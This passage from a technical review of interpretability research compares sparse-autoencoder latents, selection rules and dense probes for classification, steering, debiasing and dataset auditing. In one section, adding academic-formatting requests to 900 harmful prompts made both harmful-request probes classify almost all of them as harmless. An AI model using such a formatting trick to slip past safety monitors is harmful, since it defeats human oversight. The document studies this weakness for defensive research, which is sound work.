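| Latent chosen by description | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |
| Latent chosen by AUC on labels | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |

Choosing the latent with labels closes

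(0.917 − 0.695) / (0.940 − 0.695) ≈ 91%

of the gap between the described latent and the linear probe, and 90% of the gap to difference-in-means. For the linear probe, the figure ranges from 82% to 97% across the four layers. The dictionary is the same in the first two rows and both use one latent, so only the choice can account for the improvement.

The described latents could fail because their descriptions are wrong, or because the descriptions are right about the strongest responses but the latents cover only part of the concept. A latent that is inactive on every negative and active on 39% of the positives would have an AUC of 0.695, so low recall alone could produce the average score. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results at least partly to the descriptions, which tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. They also tested the methods with 3,600 additional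 negatives per concept, which left only about 1% of the examples positive. The order of the methods hardly changed, and the described latents still did poorly. If these latents had been precise but incomplete detectors, one might have expected them to gain on the other methods.

Choosing latents with labels may also have favored those that detect superficial cues instead of the concept. A classifier that only counted words had an average AUC of 0.914, almost the same as that of the latent chosen with labels. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical quirks of generated text. The training data contained at least two other cues. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the negatives, so a latent sensitive to GPT-4o-mini's style could separate the classes for any concept. The negatives also covered text, code and mathematics, while the positives for each concept all belonged to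 one of these genres.

GPT-4o-mini also wrote the harder negatives, which limits the AUC of a latent that responded only to whether GPT-4o-mini wrote the text. If the harder negatives made up half of the test negatives, that latent would have an AUC of about 0.75. Most of the chosen latents must have responded to something closer to the concept, though in many cases that may have been a few telltale words.

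The result is still partly encouraging for the dictionary, because a single latent came within 0.025 of a dense probe trained on the same 144 examples. The top latents in Kantamneni and colleagues' study did not generally come this close, probably because the study's 113 tasks were unrelated to the SAE's list of latents.

### Using every latent

Another option is to skip selection entirely. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*. Boltz-1 is a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. It has a trunk that processes the amino acid sequence and a diffusion module that generates the coordinates of the atoms. The researchers trained SAEs on each part, with 2,048 latents, 256 of them active at a time. They then fitted probes to classify each amino acid in a protein as part of a helix, a strand or a coil.

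In the trunk, a probe on all 2,048 latents reached about 97% of the dense probe's F1. The best single latents did much worse, with an F1 of 0.73 for helices and 0.51 for strands, compared with the dense probe's 0.85 and 0.82. These were already the best latents according to the labels, so a better ranking could not have helped much. Most of the shortfall came from using only one latent, because the full dictionary contained the information.

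In the diffusion module, even the probe on all latents reached only about 82% of the dense probe's F1, so the full set of latents contained less usable information than the dense probe's input.

These SAEs are unusually dense, with one in eight latents active at once, which makes it easier to retain information. The probes also had plenty of training data, since every amino acid in hundreds of proteins had a label. With only 20 labeled examples, the benefits of selection might outweigh its drawbacks. Gallifant and colleagues compared the whole dictionary with selected latents on language models, and neither was clearly better.

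### Choosing latents for interventions

All the results so far measure classification, or how well the values of the chosen units predict a label. In intervention experiments, researchers change the chosen latents and check what happens to the model or its representations. Selection accounts for anywhere from none to nearly all of the success in these experiments.

Wu and colleagues used the same latents for detection and steering. To steer Gemma toward a concept, they added the latent's decoder direction to the activations. They had a language model rate the responses for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 2. The latents chosen by description scored 0.165 and those chosen with labels scored 0.157, so using labels raised detection AUC by 0.22 but did not improve steering. The linear probe, one of the best detectors,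 scored only 0.098 on steering.

Selection may still matter for steering. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that *AxBench* underrated SAEs. When its supervised pipeline selected and described the latents, steering came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a finetuning method that trains small additions to a model's weights. LoRA had scored 0.615 in Wu and colleagues' test, several times as much as either set of latents. The pipeline changes both the choice of latents and their descriptions, so the improvement can't be credited to selection alone. But the result shows that the existing dictionary contained much better latents for steering than either of the earlier rules had found.

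In a smaller and more controlled setting, the same labels helped with both classification and intervention. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoSAE*, finetuned the small language model GPT-2 on invented facts about 20 people, covering 18 relations such as father, employer and birth city. They assigned one latent to each relation, either arbitrarily or by mean difference. To measure classification, they asked the model a question and checked whether the latent assigned to the right relation was the most active. To measure intervention, they set that latent to zero, turned on the latent for another relation and checked whether the answer changed accordingly, for example from the person's father to their employer. They repeated both tests with facts about 18 kinds of animals.

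| Test | Random assignment | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, classification | 4.3% | 77.9% |
| Biographies, intervention | 2.2% | 81.8% |
| Animals, classification | 1.9% | 60.7% |
| Animals, intervention | 5.3% | 40.5% |

Guessing among 18 options would be right 5.6% of the time, so the random latents were useless as detectors. This is a harsher control than the random latents in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, because there was no fitted probe to extract whatever weak information the latents had. The strong results for mean difference may depend on the data. The biographical questions followed fixed templates, so a latent that distinguished the relations had few accidental patterns to track. The same method was much less successful with broader categories. Switching between groups of relations, such as employment and immediate family, worked in only 12.2%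 of cases.

In Boltz-1, too, directions that detected a structure did not always increase its share when added. Adding the dense probe's direction for coils raised the share of coil in the predicted structures by 6.1 percentage points, while the best coil latent had no such effect. The dense probe's direction for strands detected them with an F1 of 0.78 on new proteins, but adding it left the share of strands unchanged. Jedryszek and colleagues suspect that the model builds strands from a separate representation of pairs of amino acids, which their edits did not reach.

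### When the ranking adds little

In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) found that the dictionary mattered much more than the ranking of latents. They wanted to remove unwanted information, such as a document's language, from embeddings, which are vectors that summarize documents. Two documents about the same court case should have similar embeddings even if one is in German and the other in French.

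Their method has four steps:

1. Group the embeddings into clusters, without using language labels.
2. Train an SAE on the embeddings and rank its latents by how much information their activity provides about the clusters.
3. Take the decoder directions of the top 32 latents and measure each embedding's position along them.
4. Apply a linear transformation that removes the information in those 32 positions while changing the embeddings as little as possible.

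The researchers then trained a new linear probe to recover the language or source from the edited embeddings. One collection contained summaries of Swiss court decisions in three languages, and the other contained summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three sources. A lower AUC is better here, and 0.5 means the probe does no better than chance.

| Directions used for the edit | Swiss decisions | US cases |
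|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 32 random directions | 0.819 | 0.887 |
| 32 random latents | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| 32 top-ranked latents | 0.616 | 0.727 |

Replacing random directions with random latents lowered the AUC by 0.19 and 0.15, and ranking the latents lowered it by only another 0.01 to 0.02. Part of the first drop arose because the random directions changed the embeddings less than the random latents did. Using more random directions to match the size of the change lowered their AUC to 0.781 and 0.861, still far above the result for random latents. Even ranking with the true languages or sources instead of the clusters improved the AUC by at most 0.005.

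These results need not contradict the probing test in which 20 random latents were nearly useless, because the random draws were very different. Kiepura and colleagues considered only latents that were active on between 2% and 98% of documents. That left 64 to 200 latents in the fits they checked, so a random set of 32 contained 16% to 50% of the candidates and would usually share many latents with the top 32. The advantage of ranking was clearest when they used fewer latents. Editing 32 directions in a 384-dimensional embedding can also remove a lot of information even if many of them are poorly chosen.

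Removing the top-ranked SAE latents worked clearly better than removing random directions, but removing the leading principal components lowered the AUC further, to 0.600 and 0.677, for a change of the same size. Useful directions for this task therefore did not have to come from an SAE. On the Swiss decisions, however, removing the principal components also made matching versions of the same decision somewhat harder to find.

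A ranking can also do as badly as a random draw if it uses the wrong criterion. In another test, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranked latents by how much worse the model's predictions got without them, then searched the top 50 for five latents that could switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". This worked in about 65% of cases for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0% for random latents. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the top-ranked latents also had a success rate of 0%, because the top ranks went to latents that jointly reconstruct the dominant direction in the model's activations. Excluding those latents raised the rate to 4.2%.

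### Crossing dictionaries with selection rules

Experiments that change only the dictionary or only the selection rule can't fully separate their effects, because the value of each may depend on the other. In the frozen-encoder comparison described earlier, probes on one latent, chosen by a labeled ranking, reached an accuracy of 0.65 with random encoder directions and 0.70 with a trained SAE. If randomly chosen units from the two dictionaries had scored 0.51 and 0.52, the trained SAE would have improved accuracy by 0.01 with random selection but by 0.05 with the labeled ranking.

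| Dictionary | Random choice (invented) | Choice with labels (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Random encoder | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Trained SAE | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The total gain from the worst cell to the best is 0.19. If we change the dictionary first, it adds 0.01 and the labels then add 0.18. If we introduce the labels first, they add 0.14 and the dictionary adds 0.05. Both accounts are correct, and the difference between them is the interaction:

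(0.70 − 0.52) − (0.65 − 0.51) = 0.04

This part of the gain requires both a good latent in the dictionary and labels to find it, so it can't be attributed to either alone. Measuring it requires all four cells of the experiment.

Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a design of this kind in their survey. It would apply the same supervised and unsupervised selection rules to several SAE dictionaries, on fixed training, validation and test splits. It would also include dense probes for prediction and directions taken straight from the activations for control. Every method would get the same labels and tuning effort. For interventions, the design adds a third factor, comparing edits that are always on with edits that a separate classifier switches on when needed. It would measure both the effect on the target behavior and how much of the model's other abilities survives. They note that until someone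 controls these factors, it remains a hypothesis that selection explains the disagreements between existing studies.

Lamsiyah and colleagues present the design as a direction for future research. None of the experiments described here covers it in full, though some come fairly close. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests two selection rules on each of two dictionaries, a standard SAE and an SAE trained after removing the dominant direction from the activations. It also includes a dense probe. Averaged over the eight models, random latents scored 47.0% and 47.1% on the two dictionaries, and latents chosen with labels scored 78.2% and 78.4%. The choice of latents mattered far more than the choice between these dictionaries. But both dictionaries are trained SAEs, so the result does not show what training an SAE contributes.

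Kiepura and colleagues tested random directions, random latents and ranked latents, which covers three of the four cells. They did not rank a large pool of random directions. Gurnee and colleagues did rank random combinations of neurons, on the task of recognizing compound words, and found them less predictive than the best individual neurons. With their random draws, they also cover three cells, but they averaged those draws over a much wider range of tasks.

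A full version for classification could test four dictionaries (a trained SAE, a random encoder with the same L0, principal components and raw neurons) with four selection rules (a random draw, descriptions, mean difference and no selection). The random dictionary would need descriptions produced in the same way as the SAE's, or the comparison would favor the SAE. Adding random draws from latents that are active about as often as the chosen ones would show how much of the benefit of labels comes from avoiding inactive latents and how much from finding relevant ones.

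Every method, including the dense probe, would get the same number of labeled examples. With 144 examples, a probe on described latents could use all of them to fit its weights and set its penalty, while a probe on ranked latents would also have to use them to rank the latents. The experiment would also need several values of k, several random draws and several SAE training seeds.

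## Using selected latents to inspect data and edit a probe

SAE probes may be worth using even if they are no more accurate than dense ones, because people can interpret their weights. For example, if a probe puts a large weight on a latent for question marks, the data may have a problem, and a person can remove that latent from the probe. We learn very little from a large weight on a raw coordinate. Whether this advantage justifies using an SAE depends on what researchers could have done without one.

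### From ranking to retesting

Take the earlier example of a probe for French trained on parliamentary debates in French and novels in English. To find and remove accidental cues, we could take these steps:

1. Rank the latents on the training set and keep the top 20.
2. Read the texts on which each latent is most active.
3. Judge whether the latent has to do with French or with something else, such as politics.
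4. Remove the irrelevant latents by setting their values to zero.
5. Refit the probe on the others.
6. Retest it on texts where politics no longer predicts the language.

Reading a latent's automatic description is not a safe substitute for step 2. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Step 5 can also undo step 4, because the new fit may move weight to other latents that carry the same cue. Step 6 is often the hardest, since it requires examples that contain the cue without the concept, or the concept without the cue.

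### Cues in data on harmful requests

When Bricken and colleagues trained SAE probes on synthetic prompts about biology, the probes often had a large negative weight on a latent for academic formatting. The latent responded to requests for a certain word count or italic headers, and its activation moved the probe's prediction toward "harmless". In three of the synthetic datasets, it was active on 10–15% of prompts, most of them harmless. The correlation held in this data, but anyone could exploit it by asking for dangerous information in the form of a paper.

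To try this, the researchers wrote three formatting requests that strongly activated the latent and added each one to 300 harmful prompts. Both the SAE probe and the dense probe classified almost all of the 900 prompts as harmless, so the latent had led the researchers to a weakness that both probes shared. As a baseline, they read the texts that most activated the raw coordinates with the largest weights. This led them to phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which did not often make either probe misclassify a prompt. The baseline was weak, though, because they examined the coordinates one at a time instead of the dense probe's whole direction.

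Removing the latent and retraining the SAE probe made the probe worse on all but two of the synthetic datasets and had no clear effect on the human-written prompts. This doesn't mean that removing the latent was a mistake, because several of the test sets contained the same cue, so a probe could score higher by using it. The 900 altered prompts would be a better test of the edited probe.

Smith and colleagues found a similar problem while preparing their harmful-request data. One of the best latents for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, because the harmful prompts were all instructions while the harmless collection included questions. The two collections also differed in details like how often prompts ended in brackets. The researchers removed these formatting differences before the test described earlier.

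They were not sure they would have noticed the question marks with dense probes alone, but thought simpler methods could plausibly have found the same problems given more time. Counting punctuation marks in each class would have revealed this one. They also pointed out that the SAE does not have to be for the model they want to monitor, because the fault is in the data. Someone could therefore use a public SAE for a small model to check the training data for a probe on a larger one.

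### Wrong labels and last tokens

CoLA is a dataset of English sentences with labels for whether each is grammatical. In an SAE with a million latents, Kantamneni and colleagues found one that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text and had an AUC of 0.76. It was also active on some sentences that CoLA labels grammatical, such as "He will can go". The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. In an earlier check, native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels.

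They then used the original labels to train a dense probe, a probe on 128 latents and a probe on the single latent, and scored all three against the models' votes. All three had about the same accuracy overall. On the disputed sentences, where the vote contradicted the label, the single latent did best, the 128 latents came next and the dense probe was considerably worse.

This advantage has a cost. If d is a classifier's accuracy on the disputed quarter of the sentences and u its accuracy on the rest, then

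overall accuracy = 0.25d + 0.75u

If two classifiers have the same overall accuracy, the one with the higher d has the lower u. At 75% overall accuracy, for instance, a classifier that gets 60% of the disputed sentences right gets 80% of the others right, and one that gets 20% of the disputed sentences right gets 93% of the others right. The single latent was probably less affected by wrong labels because it could not fit any of the labels very closely.

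The votes can also be wrong. One of the supposed labeling errors was "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did". This word order is unusual but correct, so CoLA's label is right. If the latent and the language models both tend to treat rare constructions as errors, the latent's score on the disputed sentences is too high.

The researchers could also use the dense probe to find labeling errors. They listed the sentences labeled grammatical that the probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical, found examples such as "Susan hopes herself to sleep", and reached the same conclusion about the dataset.

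Another dataset contains texts labeled as written by a person or by ChatGPT. The best single latent had an AUC of 0.82. Its description mentioned statistics and measurements, but it mostly activated on periods and other punctuation. The probes used only the last token, so the researchers checked how the texts ended. The AI texts were more likely to end in a period and the human texts in a space.

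Nanda suggested checking whether a dense probe would reveal the same cue. The researchers computed the probe's score w·x on 2.8 million tokens of general text and looked at the tokens with the highest average scores. Six of the top ten contained a period. Subhash and Josh write that they were surprised this worked.

A dense probe has only one direction, however, so its strongest cue can hide the others. If a period adds 5 to a token's score and another cue adds 2, the top of the list may show only periods. Subhash and Josh expect this baseline to fail when the false cue is only the second or third most relevant latent. Correcting the first cue, refitting the dense probe and reading the list again could help, but takes more work. Subhash and Josh also found latents considerably easier to use, because the website Neuronpedia already provides tools for inspecting them.

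Other faults would be easy to check for without a probe. In three news-topic tasks, the same latent ranked first, with an AUC of about 0.99. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute this to the length of the texts, and a classifier given only the token count could confirm this explanation.

### Comparing datasets without a probe

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used latents to describe data without training a classifier. They ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 65,000 latents were active anywhere in each text. To compare two datasets, they ranked latents by how much more often each was active in one than in the other. This is essentially mean-difference ranking on binarized latents, with the dataset name as the label.

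A language model summarized the top latents as up to ten proposed differences, and another step checked each proposal against every text. This method found larger differences than two others in which language models compared the texts directly, and those two cost two to eight times as much. For example, it found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models.

Jiang and colleagues also planted 10 texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Latents that tended to occur together revealed the combinations. A language model that read the whole collection found them only in some orderings of the texts. In the training data of Tulu-3, an open model, the researchers found that math prompts in a particular format led the model to write "I hope it is correct".

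These are good results for exploring data, but the researchers mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the language-model steps, and newer models may be more reliable. They also did not try comparing datasets using a dense probe with a list of its top tokens, so the SAE may not have been necessary for that task. In the exchange with Marks about the DeepMind study, Nanda said most of the interesting applications of SAEs were in generating hypotheses and making discoveries.

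### Pruning latents by their descriptions

Kantamneni and colleagues tried to improve SAE probes under distribution shift by removing irrelevant latents. They used three tasks on which these probes had transferred badly: the "living room" task, judging whether a passage answers a question, and judging whether a historical figure was a politician. For each task, they took the eight latents with the largest mean differences and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe them. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the descriptions by relevance. The researchers told o1 how the test data would differ so that it could rank latents that might fail there lower. They fitted probes on the most relevant latent, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

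| Task | Change in shifted AUC after pruning |
|---|---|
| "Living room" in translation | +0.024 |
| Passage answers question | +0.052 |
| Politician | −0.077 |

The gains are for pruning from eight latents to one. The researchers call the third change an increase in the main text, but they report in the figure caption that one dataset did not improve, and in the appendix that pruning failed on the politician task. They also conclude that this task needs all eight latents, which makes sense only if the AUC fell. The three changes add up to almost zero, so the experiment is weak evidence for pruning in general.

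The rankings were not very informative. On the "living room" task, o1 ranked the latent for laboratory equipment last, although that latent had the highest French AUC. The rank correlation with the French AUCs is only 0.17 for o1's ordering and 0.21 for ordering by English AUC, so the descriptions predicted transfer no better than the original labels did. With only eight latents, both correlations are very uncertain.

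### Removing a known cue without labels for it

Marks objects that in ordinary sparse probing, nobody's understanding of the latents affects the result. He recommends a fairer test in which people whitelist or blacklist latents for the probe. Pruning with o1 comes closer to this, although it replaces human judgment with a language model's reading of short descriptions.

He attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering unanticipated problems. He puts more weight on cases where people know what they want to exclude but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model might report what it believes or what it expects its human overseer to believe. If the two agree on every training question, the labels can't show which one the model is reporting.

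In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had already built a blacklisting test using a method they call SHIFT. Their data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifier was a linear probe on Pythia-70M, a small language model.

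SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier. If m(x) is the classifier's loss on a biography x, the effect of a latent with value a is m(x with a set to 0) − m(x). The researchers approximated this with gradients for latents throughout the model and kept the 67 with large effects.
2. Read texts on which these latents are active, along with the words they promote, and judge whether each latent is relevant to profession. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including latents that promote female-associated language.
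3. Set those latents to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased training set.

Step 1 uses the profession labels, as mean-difference ranking would, but no step uses gender labels or biographies of male nurses and female professors. The table gives results on the balanced test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

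| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 latents removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

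SHIFT with retraining was as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining could have brought the bias back if the model still contained usable information about gender, but the classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell slightly. The concept bottleneck, a classifier whose only inputs are how closely an activation matches each of a list of named concepts, also needed no gender labels but worked less well.

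Using dictionary latents instead of neurons mattered. Marks and colleagues gave up on using SHIFT with neurons because they could interpret essentially none of them. Even when they used gender labels to choose the neurons, removing those neurons helped much less than removing latents did.

### Deleting gendered words

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (2025) describes a simpler solution to the task: deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training set and then training an ordinary probe. At layer 1 of the same model, this probe was 93.7% accurate on balanced data and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining.

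At layer 4, which SHIFT used, deleting words gave only 86.5%. The two layers would probably look equally good on the biased data, so someone without balanced data might not know to choose layer 1. Even so, the baseline is strong enough to show that the task did not require an SAE.

The post also suggests that much of SHIFT's effect came from removing latents in the embedding layer, where each activation depends on a single token. This makes SHIFT similar to deleting words. Removing just 10 latents from that layer gave an accuracy of 85.6% overall and 72.3% on the worst group, while removing the other 45 latents gave 84% and 58.5%.

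A commenter who accepted this criticism noted that SHIFT can still expose a cue nobody had noticed, while deleting words requires knowing the cue in advance. Marks says the simple baseline makes him less confident that SHIFT will work on more complicated cues, but he still thinks interpretability could solve this kind of problem where almost no other technique could. For example, a list of words would not be enough to separate honesty from telling people what they want to hear.

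Benchmarks provide little evidence on harder cases. SAEBench includes a test based on SHIFT, called Spurious Correlation Removal. But Chanin found that the test fails several reliability checks at its standard settings and advises against using it to evaluate SAEs.

### When a reader knows more than the labels

When a cue matches the label on every training example, a person who marks a latent as irrelevant supplies information that the labels lack, up to one bit per latent. In SHIFT, the 67 judgments came from people who knew that gender should not affect the prediction. Smith and colleagues knew that questions can be harmful, though their training data contained no harmful ones.

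This only works if the dictionary has separate latents for the cue and the concept, and if the person inspecting them can tell them apart. Even a clearly relevant latent, such as the one for living rooms, may fail on new data. If the training data already contains many counterexamples, an ordinary probe may learn to ignore the cue without anyone inspecting latents.

The reader's judgments are also a form of supervision, so a fair baseline should use the same knowledge that SHIFT does. Deleting gendered words is one such baseline. The time spent reading 67 latents could instead go into finding and labeling biographies of male nurses. One commenter asked Marks whether the problem would arise in practice if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

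Some of the added knowledge may come from the texts rather than from the person reading them. Marks and colleagues interpreted their latents using the Pile, a large collection of general text that presumably includes examples of male nurses and female professors. In a discussion of *Hard DBIC*, which is about telling apart classifiers that behave identically on the available data, one participant argued that SHIFT works mostly because of such examples. A member of the SHIFT team disagreed and strongly expected that people could interpret the latents about as well from the biased biographies alone. Repeating step 2 with only those biographies would test this.
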